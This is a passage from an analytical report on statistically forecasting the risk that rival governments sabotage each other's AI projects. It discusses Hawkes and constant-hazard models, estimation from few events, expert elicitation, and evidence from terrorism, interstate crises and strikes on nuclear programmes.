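The logarithm of an estimated constant rate has a standard error of about 1/√N after N disruptions. With five disruptions, the 95% interval extends by a factor of e^(1.96/√5) = 2.4 either way, so the interval for the rate in the example is 0.21 to 1.2 a year. Narrowing it to 20% either way would take about 116 disruptions. The same rule applies to the rate at which relations turn tense, so a history with eight tense periods determines that rate to within a factor of two.

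If there have been no disruptions, the best estimate of the rate is zero, but much higher rates remain possible. At a rate of λ per year, the probability of four years without a disruption is e^(−4λ), which is 5% when λ is 0.75. The 95% upper bound after four such years is therefore about 0.75 a year, or one disruption every 16 months.

These limits apply to the simplest model, which has one parameter. The models of provoked disruptions have several parameters, and three features of the AI record make these harder to estimate than one would expect from the number of disruptions alone.

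### Capability has risen with the calendar

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, is a natural choice for the capability level, A. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Reasoning models work through many intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that month, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. Across the 13 models that set a record in this period, the correlation between score and release date is 0.99.

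Such steady progress is a problem for estimation, because anything else that has risen steadily since 2024 fits the record equally well. Investment in data centres, tension over chip exports and newspapers' interest in AI might all have done so. Suppose the hazard rises by 5% with each index point. If the index rises by 14 points a year, the hazard doubles every year, and a forecaster cannot tell from the record whether it does so because of AI or for unrelated reasons. If the index then slows to seven points a year, the hazard will double over the next two years in the first case and quadruple in the second.

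A forecaster could include both the index and a calendar trend in the model to estimate their effects separately. But with a correlation of 0.99 between them, the standard error of the capability effect is about seven times as large as it would be without the trend. Restoring the original precision would take about 50 times as many disruptions.

Comparing targets at the same date would help more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at 161.6, and Thinking Machines' Inkling, at 148.7, both came out in July 2026, and the gap between them equals 11 months of progress at the frontier. If attackers chose the more advanced laboratory more often, that would be evidence of a level effect, provided the forecaster could adjust for differences in size and security.

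The index has an arbitrary zero, because Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and the estimate of a depends on where that zero is. The score rose by a factor of 1.19 between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5, so if the hazard doubled between them, a would be 4. If Epoch AI had set the two reference models to 30 and 50 instead, o1-mini and Claude Fable 5 would score 36.6 and 62.5, and the same doubling would make a 1.3. A forecaster who uses the index should therefore make the hazard grow exponentially with it, as in λ = c · e^(kA), so that moving the zero changes only c.

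The same scores give a rough measure of the lead. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026. The American model GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that level in early March, so the American lead was a little over four months. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3, 154.7 to 159.7, implies a lead of about three to seven months. This is the lead in released models only, and a government's beliefs about the lead may be quite different.

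Time horizons would avoid the problem of the arbitrary zero. A model's time horizon, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, is the length of task the model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Zero hours is a true zero, so a power of A makes sense. But METR's tests now have too few hard tasks to measure the best models well. METR (2026) wrote in January that its enlarged set of tasks contained relatively few that the latest models could not do, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the set nearly saturated. On *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, METR warns that it may skip some releases entirely. It also considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

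As models near the limit of what the available tasks can measure, capability estimates depend more on how the analyst processes the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. The correction therefore changed the estimated speed of progress as well as the level of capability. Saturation could cause a more serious error in a hazard model. If measured capability levelled off while real capability kept rising, disruptions might become more frequent during the apparent plateau, and a forecaster would wrongly look for another cause.

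### The speed of progress has changed once

The exponent b determines whether faster progress makes a milestone safer or more dangerous to reach. Estimating it requires data from periods of fast and slow progress, and the index covers only two such periods. According to Epoch AI, the best models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, and reasoning models improved by 14.

Suppose, with invented counts, that two disruptions happened in the 18 months before September 2024 and five in the 24 months after it. The rate rose from 1.33 to 2.5 a year, a factor of 1.9, while speed rose by a factor of 2.3. The ratio of the logarithms of these factors gives b = 0.74, which would mean slightly fewer disruptions per milestone when progress is faster. But the 95% interval runs from −1.2 to 2.7, so it includes both a hazard that falls when progress speeds up and one that rises with more than the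 square of speed. Estimating b to within 0.5 would need about 90 disruptions, divided evenly between the two periods. Even then, the estimate would not separate the effect of speed from the effects of the higher level of capability in the second period, or of anything else that grew in those years.

The change in the speed of AI progress is also hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight growth curves, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, on four measures of capability. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the best fit was a separate straight line for reasoning models, two to three times as steep as the line for earlier models. Several other curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, which gives models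 only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can train models intensively because computers can check the answers automatically.

Using quarterly changes would add variation in measured speed, but most of it would be noise. Recent index scores have a standard error of about two points. If the errors are independent, a speed calculated from two scores three months apart has a standard error of 11 points a year, almost as large as the average speed of 14. Random errors in measured speed also tend to push the estimate of b towards zero, which understates the effect of speed.

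### A rising background rate looks like self-excitation

If the background rate rises over time, disruptions bunch towards the end of the record. In a Hawkes process with a constant background rate, only disruptions setting off others can account for this bunching, so the estimated branching ratio is too high.

Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, measured how much a change in the background rate can inflate the estimated branching ratio. They simulated two series of events, each with a branching ratio of 0.5, joined them end to end and fitted one Hawkes model to the combined series. When the two background rates differed by 40%, the estimate was 0.9, which would mean an average cluster of ten events instead of two. When they differed by 60%, the estimate was 1. Each series contained roughly 100,000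 events, so a longer record would not have corrected the error.

They then simulated 14 years of stock trading in which no event set off any other. They kept the event rate constant within each day and set it from the real number of price changes that day. The estimated branching ratio was close to 1 for almost the whole period, although the true value was zero.

For an example on a scale closer to AI disruptions, suppose that disruptions happen independently, at a rate of 1 a year for ten years and 4 a year for the next ten. Five-year totals then average 12.5, with a variance of 69. In a Hawkes process with short lags, the variance of such totals is 1/(1 − n)² times the average. A forecaster who used this formula would estimate the branching ratio n at 0.57, even though the disruptions were independent.

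Short records also cause an error in the opposite direction. Filimonov and Sornette point out that a model treats an event as spontaneous if its trigger happened before the record began, and that some later consequences fall after the record ends. Both effects lower the estimated branching ratio and grow with the decay time. If governments take a year to retaliate, a four-year record misses many of the links. There is no reason to expect this downward error to cancel the upward one.

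A forecaster can let the background rate vary, for example with the capability index, but then has to separate the effect of capability from the effects of excitation and calendar time. Filimonov and Sornette reduced this problem in their work on financial markets by leaving out days with scheduled economic announcements, which are outside events that cause bursts of trading. A forecaster could similarly leave out disruptions with a clear cause unrelated to AI.

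*Modeling and Applications of Discrete-Time Hawkes Processes* (Brisley, 2025) estimates the background rate and the kernel together without fixing the shape of either. A setting in the model shrinks the kernel at long lags, so that slow changes count as background. On American terrorism incidents, which consist mostly of long quiet periods and sudden clusters, the method predicted new data better than standard Hawkes models for counts. But the setting assumes that slow changes are not retaliation, so it would suit hackers who strike back within days better than a government that waits a year.

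### How many events separate a Hawkes process from a Poisson process

In *A new method for augmenting short time series*, Utkarsh, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested how often a forecaster could recognise self-excitation. They simulated 20 records of 30 events each, ten from a Hawkes process with a branching ratio of 0.57 and ten from a Poisson process with the same average rate. They compared the two models on every record using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises a model by one unit of log-likelihood for each parameter. Their Hawkes model has four parameters and the Poisson process has one, so the Hawkes model must improve the log-likelihood by more than 3 to be preferred and by about 6 for 95% confidence.

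Most single records were inconclusive, but Utkarsh and colleagues could tell the two processes apart when they pooled ten records, or 300 events. The Hawkes example with n = 0.6 has a long-run rate of 1.25 disruptions a year. At that rate, 30 disruptions would take 24 years and 300 would take 240.

The number depends on how strong the excitation is. *Testing procedures based on maximum likelihood estimation for Marked Hawkes processes* (2024) reports clear results only when excitation is strong enough.

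Standard significance formulas fail when comparing a Hawkes model with a Poisson model, as *A sparsity test for multivariate Hawkes processes* (2024) explains for the case where the true process is Poisson. Without excitation there is nothing to decay, so the decay time has no effect on the data and no true value to estimate. A forecaster can instead simulate 1,000 Poisson records of the same length, fit both models to each, and count how often the Hawkes model fits better by at least as much as it did on the real record.

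Even a forecaster who is sure that excitation exists cannot describe it fully from very few events. In a simulated record of six events, Utkarsh and colleagues found that the data constrained the branching ratio much more tightly than its two components, the jump in the hazard after each event and the rate of decay. A branching ratio of 0.6 could mean that each disruption raises the hazard by 7.2 a year, with the increase fading over a month on average, or by 0.6 a year, with the increase fading over a year. A laboratory needs to know which of these applies to decide how long to stay on high alert after an attack.

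Evidence about motives can partly make up for having few events. Ross and Deutsch (2026), in *The Ancestor Hawkes Process with an Application to Group Chat Data*, fit a Hawkes model by repeatedly guessing which earlier event, if any, triggered each event and re-estimating the parameters from those guesses. Investigators of sabotage often have better evidence than a guess, because a government may announce that it is retaliating. If 5 of 12 disruptions were clearly retaliation and the other 7 clearly were not, we can estimate the branching ratio without inferring it from the dates. It is about 5/12 = 0.42, with a 95% interval from about 0.17 to 1.

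### Records with missing dates and late reports

Public records often give only the number of attacks in a month. If three attacks happened in March, the second may have been retaliation for the first, or all three may have been independent. Computing the likelihood requires averaging over every possible set of dates, and for a Hawkes process this average has no usable formula.

*Neural Networks for Parameter Estimation of the Discretely Observed Hawkes Process* (Lambe, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to fit the model when a record gives counts per interval instead of exact dates. Filling in plausible dates and then fitting the model as usual gives biased estimates. Using simulation to average over many possible sets of dates is accurate but slow. Lambe and colleagues instead train a neural network on simulated records with known parameters, so that it can estimate a new record's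 parameters from its counts. In their tests, the network is as accurate as the slow method, and it gives a range for each parameter. It also handles a changing background rate and unequal intervals, which matters if one source reports by month and another by year. They apply it to weekly measles cases in Tokyo and to salmonella in New South Wales, which have far more events than any record of attacks on AI projects.

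Late reports need a different correction. Suppose victims take six months on average to discover and report sabotage, with exponentially distributed delays. Only 57% of the disruptions in the past year would be public by now, so the hazard would seem to have fallen even if it were constant. Of the disruptions in the past four years, 87.5% would be public. Four years without a report are then equivalent to only 3.5 years of complete observation, and the upper 95% bound on the rate rises from 0.75 to 0.86 a year. If victims never discover half of all sabotage, the bound rises to 1.7.

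Rounded event times can mislead a forecaster in the same way. Filimonov and Sornette simulated independent events at seven per second, grouped them by whole seconds and then spread each group over a much shorter interval. The estimated branching ratio was 0.86, although the true value was zero. If an agency publishes a year's incidents on one day, a forecaster who uses the publication date would find a huge cluster.

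### Priors and pooling

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the parameters chosen before seeing the record. For a constant rate, the gamma distribution is a convenient prior that works like an imaginary earlier record of k disruptions in T years. The prior mean is k/T, and after N disruptions in t further years the estimate becomes (k + N)/(T + t). The table shows the result after four years without a disruption.

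| Prior, as an imaginary record | Estimated rate before | Estimated rate after four quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 disruptions in 10 years | 5% a year | 3.6% a year |
| 0.5 disruptions in 2.5 years | 20% a year | 7.7% a year |
| 2 disruptions in 10 years | 20% a year | 14% a year |

The last two priors have the same mean, but the estimates after four years differ by almost a factor of two because an imaginary record of ten years carries more weight than one of 2.5 years. A forecaster therefore has to justify the prior's weight as well as its mean.

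The estimate of the exponent b depends mostly on the prior. In the example with seven disruptions, the data gave 0.74 with a standard error of 0.99. If the forecaster's prior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the combined estimate is 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.45, and the prior supplies four fifths of the information.

Pooling adds information from other rivalries. Suppose that disruption rates for comparable pairs of rivals average 0.3 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across pairs. For a new pair, this is equivalent to having already observed 2.25 disruptions in 7.5 years. After four quiet years, the pair's estimated rate is 2.25/11.5, or 0.20 a year. If the pairs are nearly alike, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the estimate is 0.29, because the four quiet years are then probably due to chance.

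Utkarsh and colleagues pool only records that resemble each other. They compare the gaps between events in each pair of records with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and combine records that pass. In a study of pain reports from 39 patients with sickle cell disease, the Poisson process fitted better than the Hawkes process for 28 patients when they fitted each record alone. After pooling, the Hawkes process fitted better for 36.

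They warn that the method can give false support to a model if the records come from different processes. For AI, the test would offer little protection against this. Five disruptions in each record give only four gaps, and at the 10% level the test detects a difference only if every gap in one record is longer than every gap in the other. It could therefore fail to distinguish the rivalry between India and Pakistan from one between two chip companies, so choosing comparable cases depends on historical judgement. Conflict and cyber records offer candidates, but none comes from a race to AGI.

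### Asking experts

Expert judgement has to supply much of the prior. In a structured elicitation, an organiser privately asks each expert for a low, a middle and a high value for a quantity, lets the group discuss their reasons, and then asks again in private. The private rounds keep one confident speaker from setting everybody's answer.

The questions should be about possible events, because few people have an intuition about parameters such as b. An expert can say how many serious acts of sabotage to expect before AI reaches a given milestone, first at the present pace of progress and then at twice that pace. If the answers are 0.2 and 0.25, doubling the pace multiplies the expected number of disruptions by 1.25. This factor equals 2^(b−1), so b is about 1.3. Naming a milestone instead of a date keeps the level of capability the same in both questions. Questions without a milestone need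 a time limit, which Oscar Delaney's estimates of sabotage lacked.

The way the organiser combines the experts' answers can matter as much as the answers. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a disruption within five years at 20% and another at 80%. Averaging the probabilities gives 50%, while averaging the corresponding hazards, 4.5% and 32% a year, gives a 60% chance. Averaging the probabilities is right if exactly one of the experts has the right hazard and the organiser doesn't know which.

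Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, developed a method that weights experts by their performance on test questions. The organiser adds questions whose answers can be checked but are unknown to the experts, and gives more weight to people whose ranges are narrow and contain the truth about as often as their stated confidence implies. For AI disruptions, such questions might concern the number of large cyberattacks in a past year. Skill at these questions may not carry over to a race that has no precedent.

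Experts who read the same reports make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, ten experts provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. An organiser gains more from inviting a Chinese strategist or a chip engineer than from inviting a tenth American security analyst.

### Checking a model against the record

A forecaster can check the fitted model by time rescaling, which replaces each disruption's date with the cumulative hazard up to that date. This stretches out periods when the hazard is high. If the model is right, the rescaled dates form a Poisson process with a rate of 1, so the gaps between them are independent draws from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.

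In the example with five disruptions in ten years, the constant hazard of 0.5 a year turns the gaps into 1, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.75. The rising hazard turns them into 0.2, 1.05, 1.2, 0.75 and 1.31. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects neither model, so it does not help choose between them.

The usual version of the test is also too lenient, because the forecaster has fitted the parameters to the same record. Kling and Vetter (2024), in *On goodness-of-fit testing for self-exciting point processes*, correct for this with a bootstrap. They simulate many records from the fitted model, re-estimate the parameters on each, and measure how far the rescaled gaps are from the exponential distribution. They reject the model only if the real record's distance is large compared with those of the simulated records. They prove that the method works for hazards that vary over time without excitation, and their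 simulations suggest that it also works for Hawkes processes.

Corrections cannot make up for a short record. *Asymptotically distribution-free goodness-of-fit testing for point processes* (2025) examines a process whose events cluster without exciting one another. A short record of this process contains few clusters, so the test may fail to reject a Hawkes model even though it is wrong.

A forecaster should therefore report results from several models that fit about equally well. One way to choose them comes from Epoch AI's comparison of growth curves, which leaves out one observation or one block of observations at a time and keeps every curve that beats the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. The next table shows a range of models for an invented hazard. All four give an 18% chance of at least one disruption in the past four years, so four years without a disruption are equally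 likely under each.

| Assumption about the hazard | Hazard today | Chance of a disruption within the next five years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5% a year | 22% |
| Doubles every two years | 9.2% a year | 71% |
| Doubles every year | 15% a year | 99.9% |
| Proportional to the square of speed, and speed halves from today | 1.25% a year | 6% |

### Whether a constant hazard is good enough

A government minister given a range of 6% to 99.9% may reasonably ask for a simpler model. The simplest is a constant hazard, and there is a good case for using it when there is so little data.

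The constant hazard has one parameter, and five disruptions are barely enough to estimate it. If the forecaster in the ten-year example lets the hazard vary as a power of time, the best-fitting exponent is 0.7, but this raises the log-likelihood by only 0.6. The AIC penalty for the extra parameter is equivalent to 1 unit of log-likelihood, so the constant hazard has the better AIC. The 95% interval for the exponent runs from −0.8 to 2.2, and a ten-year forecast based on 0.7 would mostly extrapolate noise.

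A constant hazard is also hard to manipulate, because anyone can check it by dividing the number of disruptions by the number of years. An analyst with four free parameters can produce almost any forecast and defend each choice.

A constant-hazard model sets a, b and the branching ratio to zero, so it already implies that faster progress makes every milestone safer to reach. If a government asked whether to speed up progress, the answer would come entirely from the forecaster's choice of a simple model.

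Simple models are also preferred more because data are scarce than because the hazard is simple. In Utkarsh and colleagues' study, the constant rate was the better model for most patients when they were analysed one at a time, but for almost none once there was more data. Observing no disruptions at an index score of 140 is weak evidence about the hazard at 180, yet a constant hazard model assumes that the two hazards are the same.

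The constant hazard is therefore a useful benchmark. A forecaster with a more elaborate model should show the constant-hazard result beside it and explain the difference. But a constant hazard cannot inform decisions about the pace of AI development. Those decisions need a prior for a and b, even if it comes almost entirely from expert judgement.

The forecaster can also give each model a weight and update the weights as events unfold. Suppose the constant hazard and the hazard that doubles every two years each start with a weight of 50%. The combined chance of a disruption within five years is then 47%. One year without a disruption would raise the weight on the constant hazard to only 51.5%, but a year with one would lower it to 32%.

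## What past conflicts, cyberattacks and AI incidents can tell us

Few attacks by rivals on each other's AI projects have been recorded so far, so a forecaster has to take starting values from other conflicts. Terrorism and civil conflict supply thousands of events, enough to fit a Hawkes process, but most of the attackers are small armed groups. Crises between governments resemble a race to AGI more closely, although there have been only about five a year since 1918. Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedent, but they are rare.

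### How strongly political violence excites itself

Porter and White (2012), in *Self-Exciting Hurdle Models for Terrorist Activity*, analysed terrorist attacks in Indonesia and what is now Timor-Leste from 1994 to 2007. Their data, from the Global Terrorism Database, include 250 attacks in the first seven years, which fell on only 158 days. One day had 36 attacks. In a model that counted every attack separately, such a coordinated wave would look like extreme self-excitation. Porter and White therefore use a Hawkes process in daily steps to model whether a day has any attacks, then model how many occur on the days that have them.

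In the best-fitting version, each attack day directly set off an average of 0.89 further attack days. Half of these came within 16 days, but the mean lag was 37.5 days because some came much later. In quiet times, the daily chance of an attack was 1.2%. These values imply that about 31 of the 158 attack days were spontaneous and that an average cluster would eventually include nine attack days. The chance of an attack day within the next 16 days was about 47% after an isolated attack day and 18% in quiet times.

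Porter and White then forecast each day from 2001 to 2007, re-estimating their models as they went. The last column of the table gives the logarithm of how many times more probable the actual record was under each model than under a constant rate.

| Model | Fit to 1994–2000 (AIC, lower is better) | Forecast gain, 2001–2007 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1,187.8 | 0 |
| Straight-line trend and seasons | 1,136.8 | −18.2 |
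| Curved trend and seasons | 1,138.6 | 21.6 |
| Constant background rate with self-excitation | 1,075.2 | 27.0 |

The curved trend, in which no attack influences another, achieved four fifths of the self-exciting model's gain. But a forecaster in 2000 would have had no reason to choose it, because the straight line fitted slightly better at the time. Attacks then peaked and declined, and the straight line did worse than a constant rate. The self-exciting model adapted by itself, because recent attacks raise its forecast and quiet weeks lower it.

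A Hawkes process is useful for forecasting even if attacks don't cause one another. The record includes the fall of President Suharto in 1998 and East Timor's vote for independence in 1999, and either could have raised the attack rate for months. Porter and White accept that outside causes may explain part of the clustering. It is therefore safer to use the figure of 0.89 as a guide to how fast a forecast should react to an attack than as a measure of retaliation.

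The same data give some evidence on whether attackers run out of means. After a day with many attacks, the next attack day might be smaller because the attackers have spent their resources or the police have tightened security, or larger because success encourages more attacks. In the early years, Porter and White could hardly distinguish either effect from no effect. From 2001 to 2007, the model in which large attack days make further large ones more likely forecast better than a constant pattern, while the depletion model did slightly worse. This increase lasted only a few days. But bombs are easier to replace than a secret software flaw, so a state that sabotages AI projects might still run out of means.

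### Different countries, different estimates

Excitation varies widely from place to place. In *Bayesian spatiotemporal modelling of political violence and conflict events*, Browning, Patten and colleagues (2024) fitted Hawkes models with weekly time steps to events in Bangladesh, Nepal, Pakistan and Sri Lanka from 2010 to 2014. They modelled six types of event, from battles to peaceful protests, separately in each country, for 24 combinations in all. The data came from the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED), which records political violence and protests worldwide.

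Models with excitation performed better overall than a model with only a background rate for each district. But in several combinations, particularly in Sri Lanka, the estimated excitation was essentially zero. The influence of an event faded quickly in Nepal and Sri Lanka but could last for months in Bangladesh and Pakistan, especially after battles and explosions. We can't compare these estimates directly with the Indonesian 0.89 because Browning and colleagues allow for extra weeks without events. This changes the meaning of their excitation parameter, so a value above 1 no longer implies explosive growth.

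They also tried letting events influence later ones for up to 12, 26 or 52 weeks, and 52 weeks fitted best. Some groups may take a year to retaliate. But a background rate that drifts over the year would produce the same result, because their model keeps each district's background rate constant.

When Browning and colleagues started from vague priors, their algorithm often failed to settle on an answer, even with five years of weekly counts from many districts. They solved this by centring the priors on estimates from the same data, which uses the data twice and probably makes the results look more certain than they are. A forecaster with only five disruptions to AI projects could not do the same, because the first estimates would already be almost useless.

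*Forecasting Social Conflicts in Africa Using an Epidemic Type Aftershock Sequence Model* (van den Hengel and Franses, 2020) applies a relative of the Hawkes process that seismologists use for earthquakes. In this model, larger events can trigger more aftershocks, and aftershocks are more likely nearby. The paper fits the model separately to four regions, using 17,334 ACLED events from 2012 to 2017 with at least two deaths each.

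Earlier events triggered an estimated 67% of events in West Africa, 71% in Central Africa, 73% in East Africa and 80% in North Africa. In a stable Hawkes process, these shares would imply average clusters of three to five events. But the fitted process is not stable, because each event's influence fades so slowly that the event would trigger infinitely many others given unlimited time. A likely reason is that the model assumes a constant background rate, which makes a civil war that lasts for years look like one long series of triggered events.

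The number of deaths in a conflict event made little difference to how many further events it triggered. In East Africa, an event with 100 deaths triggered about 1.2 times as many as an event with two, and in Central Africa about 1.8 times as many. These figures are rough, since the range for East Africa runs from almost no difference to nearly three times as many. If disruptions to AI followed the same pattern, minor sabotage would carry almost as much risk of a chain reaction as a destructive attack. A simulation should therefore not assume that the branching ratio rises in proportion to severity.

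### Models find dangerous places better than new outbreaks

Van den Hengel and Franses used their models to forecast the number of events with at least 22 deaths in 2017. The table compares the results with those of two simple rules, one repeating the 2016 figure and the other repeating the average for 2012 to 2016.

| Region | Observed in 2017 | Aftershock model | Same as 2016 | Average, 2012–2016 |
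|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 17 | 16.7 | 58 | 54.2 |
| West | 22 | 18.3 | 39 | 61.8 |
| Central | 39 | 13.8 | 13 | 23.2 |
| East | 69 | 30.5 | 50 | 58.4 |
| All four | 147 | 79.3 | 160 | 197.6 |

The aftershock model was very accurate in the two regions where violence fell, but where violence rose it forecast less than half of the actual events. Its errors across the four regions add up to 68 events, against 103 for either simple rule, so it was more accurate on average. But it underestimated the total by almost half, while repeating the 2016 figure came within 9%. A government that worries mainly about being caught unprepared might prefer to repeat the 2016 figure.

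Browning and colleagues had a similar result when they forecast the first three months of 2015. Most counts fell within their 95% intervals, but in Bangladesh a political crisis caused a surge of riots, protests and explosions far above the forecast. The preceding year had been quiet, so the self-exciting part of the model had very few recent events from which to predict more. Such a model would likewise give a low probability to sabotage of an AI project after years of peace.

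New outbreaks of violence are hard to predict even with rich data. Christopher Blattman, an economist at the University of Chicago, and his co-authors assembled two decades of detailed records of violence in Colombia and Indonesia, with hundreds of risk factors for each year. Their machine-learning models reliably found the places where violence persists, but they were poor at predicting new outbreaks or escalations a year ahead. The researchers concluded that the forecasts fell short of a workable early-warning system, even with these unusually good data.

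An older study is more optimistic about forecasting domestic conflict. In *Self-exciting point process models for political conflict forecasting*, Johnson, Hitchman and colleagues (2017) fitted Hawkes models to conflict within Colombia and Venezuela, and the models described it closely. Their data came from the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, a database that the American defence research agency DARPA commissioned in 2008. In their view, policymakers could use such a model to anticipate rises in conflict after major events. A self-exciting model should be at its best in predicting what follows a first event, but this does not help to predict the first event itself.

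These records support a wide prior for the branching ratio. The ratio is near zero in parts of South Asia and close to 0.9 in Indonesia, so the average cluster could be anywhere from one event to nine. Governments could have a higher ratio than armed groups because they can retaliate with far greater force, or a lower one because they have diplomats and more to lose.

### Why many tense moments between governments pass

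The International Crisis Behavior project (ICB) has coded 487 crises between 1918 and 2017. In an ICB crisis, governments perceive a threat to basic values, have limited time to respond and see a heightened risk of military hostilities. A near crisis has the threat and the time pressure but not the heightened military risk. In *Tipping Points*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2022) asked why only some near crises become crises, and why statistical models are so bad at distinguishing those that do from those that don't.

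Chen and colleagues argue that crises are hard to predict partly because governments want to avoid them. Each side adjusts its demands to everything it can see about the other, so a visible change in power should affect the terms of a settlement more than the chance that bargaining fails. They compare this to a stock market, where the price already reflects public information and the next movement is hard to predict.

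A publicly known lead in AI might therefore have little effect on the hazard, while a hidden or misjudged lead might have a large one. A forecaster who could measure only the public lead might then find no relationship and wrongly conclude that leads don't matter. The argument does not hold for the very fast shifts in power that Fearon and Powell described.

Governments also react to each other's threats, and this distorts the evidence on whether threats work. Suppose a government threatens to retaliate against any attack. Its less determined rivals give up, so the attacks they would have made never appear in the data, and only the most determined rivals still attack. Threats would then seem to go together with attacks even if they prevented most of them. Mediators cause the opposite error. If they step in when a situation looks especially dangerous and prevent a crisis, the danger signs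 will seem harmless.

Other obstacles come from the record itself. Chen and colleagues point out that 487 crises are few compared with the possible combinations of causes. They cite research showing that the most important causes of war differed between the pre-1914, interwar and post-1945 periods. Pooling a century of crises provides more data but may mix several processes. Governments also keep their intentions secret, and researchers often have to rely on crude substitutes such as trade figures.

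Chen and colleagues tried to predict crises between pairs of states in each month from 1995 to 2017. Their data contained 42 crises in almost 1.1 million pair-months, or about one crisis per pair every 2,200 years. Their random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, flagged 87 pair-months as dangerous. These included all 42 crises, so the other 45 alarms were false.

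The 48% chance of a crisis after an alarm is high, but a government could not rely on it, because the model was predicting the same data it was trained on and did worse on later data. One of the strongest predictors was how often each state was involved in crises. Chen and colleagues calculated this over the whole period, so it included some information about the crises the model was supposed to predict.

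Other researchers have found the same pattern. According to Chen and colleagues, one model of disputes between states identified 125 high-risk cases, of which 44 led to a dispute. A model of war rated 30 cases as high-risk and 134 as low-risk, and war followed in 13 of the high-risk cases and 2 of the low-risk ones. Models can identify pairs of states that are very unlikely to fight, but most of their alarms about other pairs are false. For AI, a forecaster can probably establish that the United States and China are a high-risk pair, but will find it much harder to say which year is dangerous.

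Chen and colleagues used a second method to separate which states could have a crisis from when those states would have one. Changes in relative power explained the timing poorly, with a few exceptions such as the ratio between the two economies. Measures of domestic politics did better. Leaders of authoritarian states may face harsh punishment for making concessions, which makes it harder for them to back down from a hostile position. In pairs with at least one authoritarian government, threats and military moves were informative about how soon a crisis would come. The United States and China are such a pair, so a forecaster could give more weight to hostile acts between them than to similar acts between two democracies.

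The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 and 1996 illustrates how domestic politics can determine when a crisis starts. In June 1995, Taiwan's leader, Lee Teng-hui, visited Cornell University, and China later fired missiles into nearby waters. The ICB dates the crisis from the visit on 7 June. Chen and colleagues dispute that date because Lee's office had told China's leader, Jiang Zemin, about the trip in advance through a secret channel, Jiang's representative had not warned of any consequences, and China at first only protested.

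The change came in mid-June, when the army pressed Jiang to respond with military force. He was a civilian whom many officers considered weak on Taiwan, and he needed support before the Communist Party's congress in 1997. China announced the missile tests about a month after the visit. A hazard model that included China's rising military power, though a sensible input, would have missed the reason for the timing. The same situation could arise in an AI race if a national leader's position at home suddenly weakened while the lead in AI had not changed for months.

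### Whether hostile acts escalate a crisis

A hazard model must also specify how a hostile act changes later risk. Two old theories in international relations make opposite predictions. In the deterrence model, conflict escalates because threats are not credible, so firmness ends it sooner, whereas in the spiral model each hostile act provokes another, so firmness makes it worse. The spiral model is close to a Hawkes process with a positive kernel, while the deterrence model requires a kernel that can be negative.

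In *What Is Escalation?*, Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) tested both with a new dataset, ICBe, which breaks the ICB's cases into the sequence of statements and actions by each participant. The dataset combines coding by humans and by a language model. It covers 475 crises and includes steps such as raising an alert, mobilising troops, imposing a blockade, withdrawing diplomats and opening talks. Douglass and colleagues estimated whether each step tended to shorten or lengthen the rest of the crisis.

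They found support for neither theory in its classic form. The same action, such as moving troops to a border, can be followed by calm or by further trouble, depending on the circumstances. A single kernel for all hostile acts would average these opposite effects, possibly to near zero even if each is strong. For AI rivalry, this favours a model in which the response to sabotage depends on conditions such as how close the race is.

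The study has two limits as a source of parameters. It measures how long a crisis lasts, but a long crisis is not necessarily a violent one. A year of tense negotiations may be safer than a two-week crisis that ends in war. The data also begin when a crisis does, so they exclude threats that prevented one. The results can therefore help estimate the hazard after a first disruption but not the background rate.

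### Attacks on nuclear programmes

A government that bombs a rival's nuclear facility is trying to delay a technology that would shift the balance of power. In a hazard model, a state that sabotages an AI project has the same motive. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that attackers have targeted nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941.

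Most of these attacks took place during ongoing wars. An older article from Good Authority, a political science website, counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria, both of which Israel had fought in earlier wars. Iran, the article noted, had no history of direct war with Israel. Two former heads of the Israeli intelligence service Mossad had suggested that a nuclear-armed Iran would not threaten Israel's existence.

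Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in. A forecaster who relied on the lack of a direct war between Israel and Iran would have been too confident that one would not start, but the relationship had also changed, with the two countries exchanging direct strikes in April and October 2024. Past conflict is a state variable that can change within a year, so a forecaster has to update it as often as the capability index.

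If we count the 2025 campaign as one peacetime strike, there were three between 1941 and 2025, or 0.035 a year worldwide (95% interval 0.007 to 0.10). The rate per programme depends on the number at risk. If we assume ten at any time, for illustration, the average programme faced a hazard of about 0.35% a year. The hazard varied widely between programmes, because states were unlikely to bomb a friendly state's research reactor.

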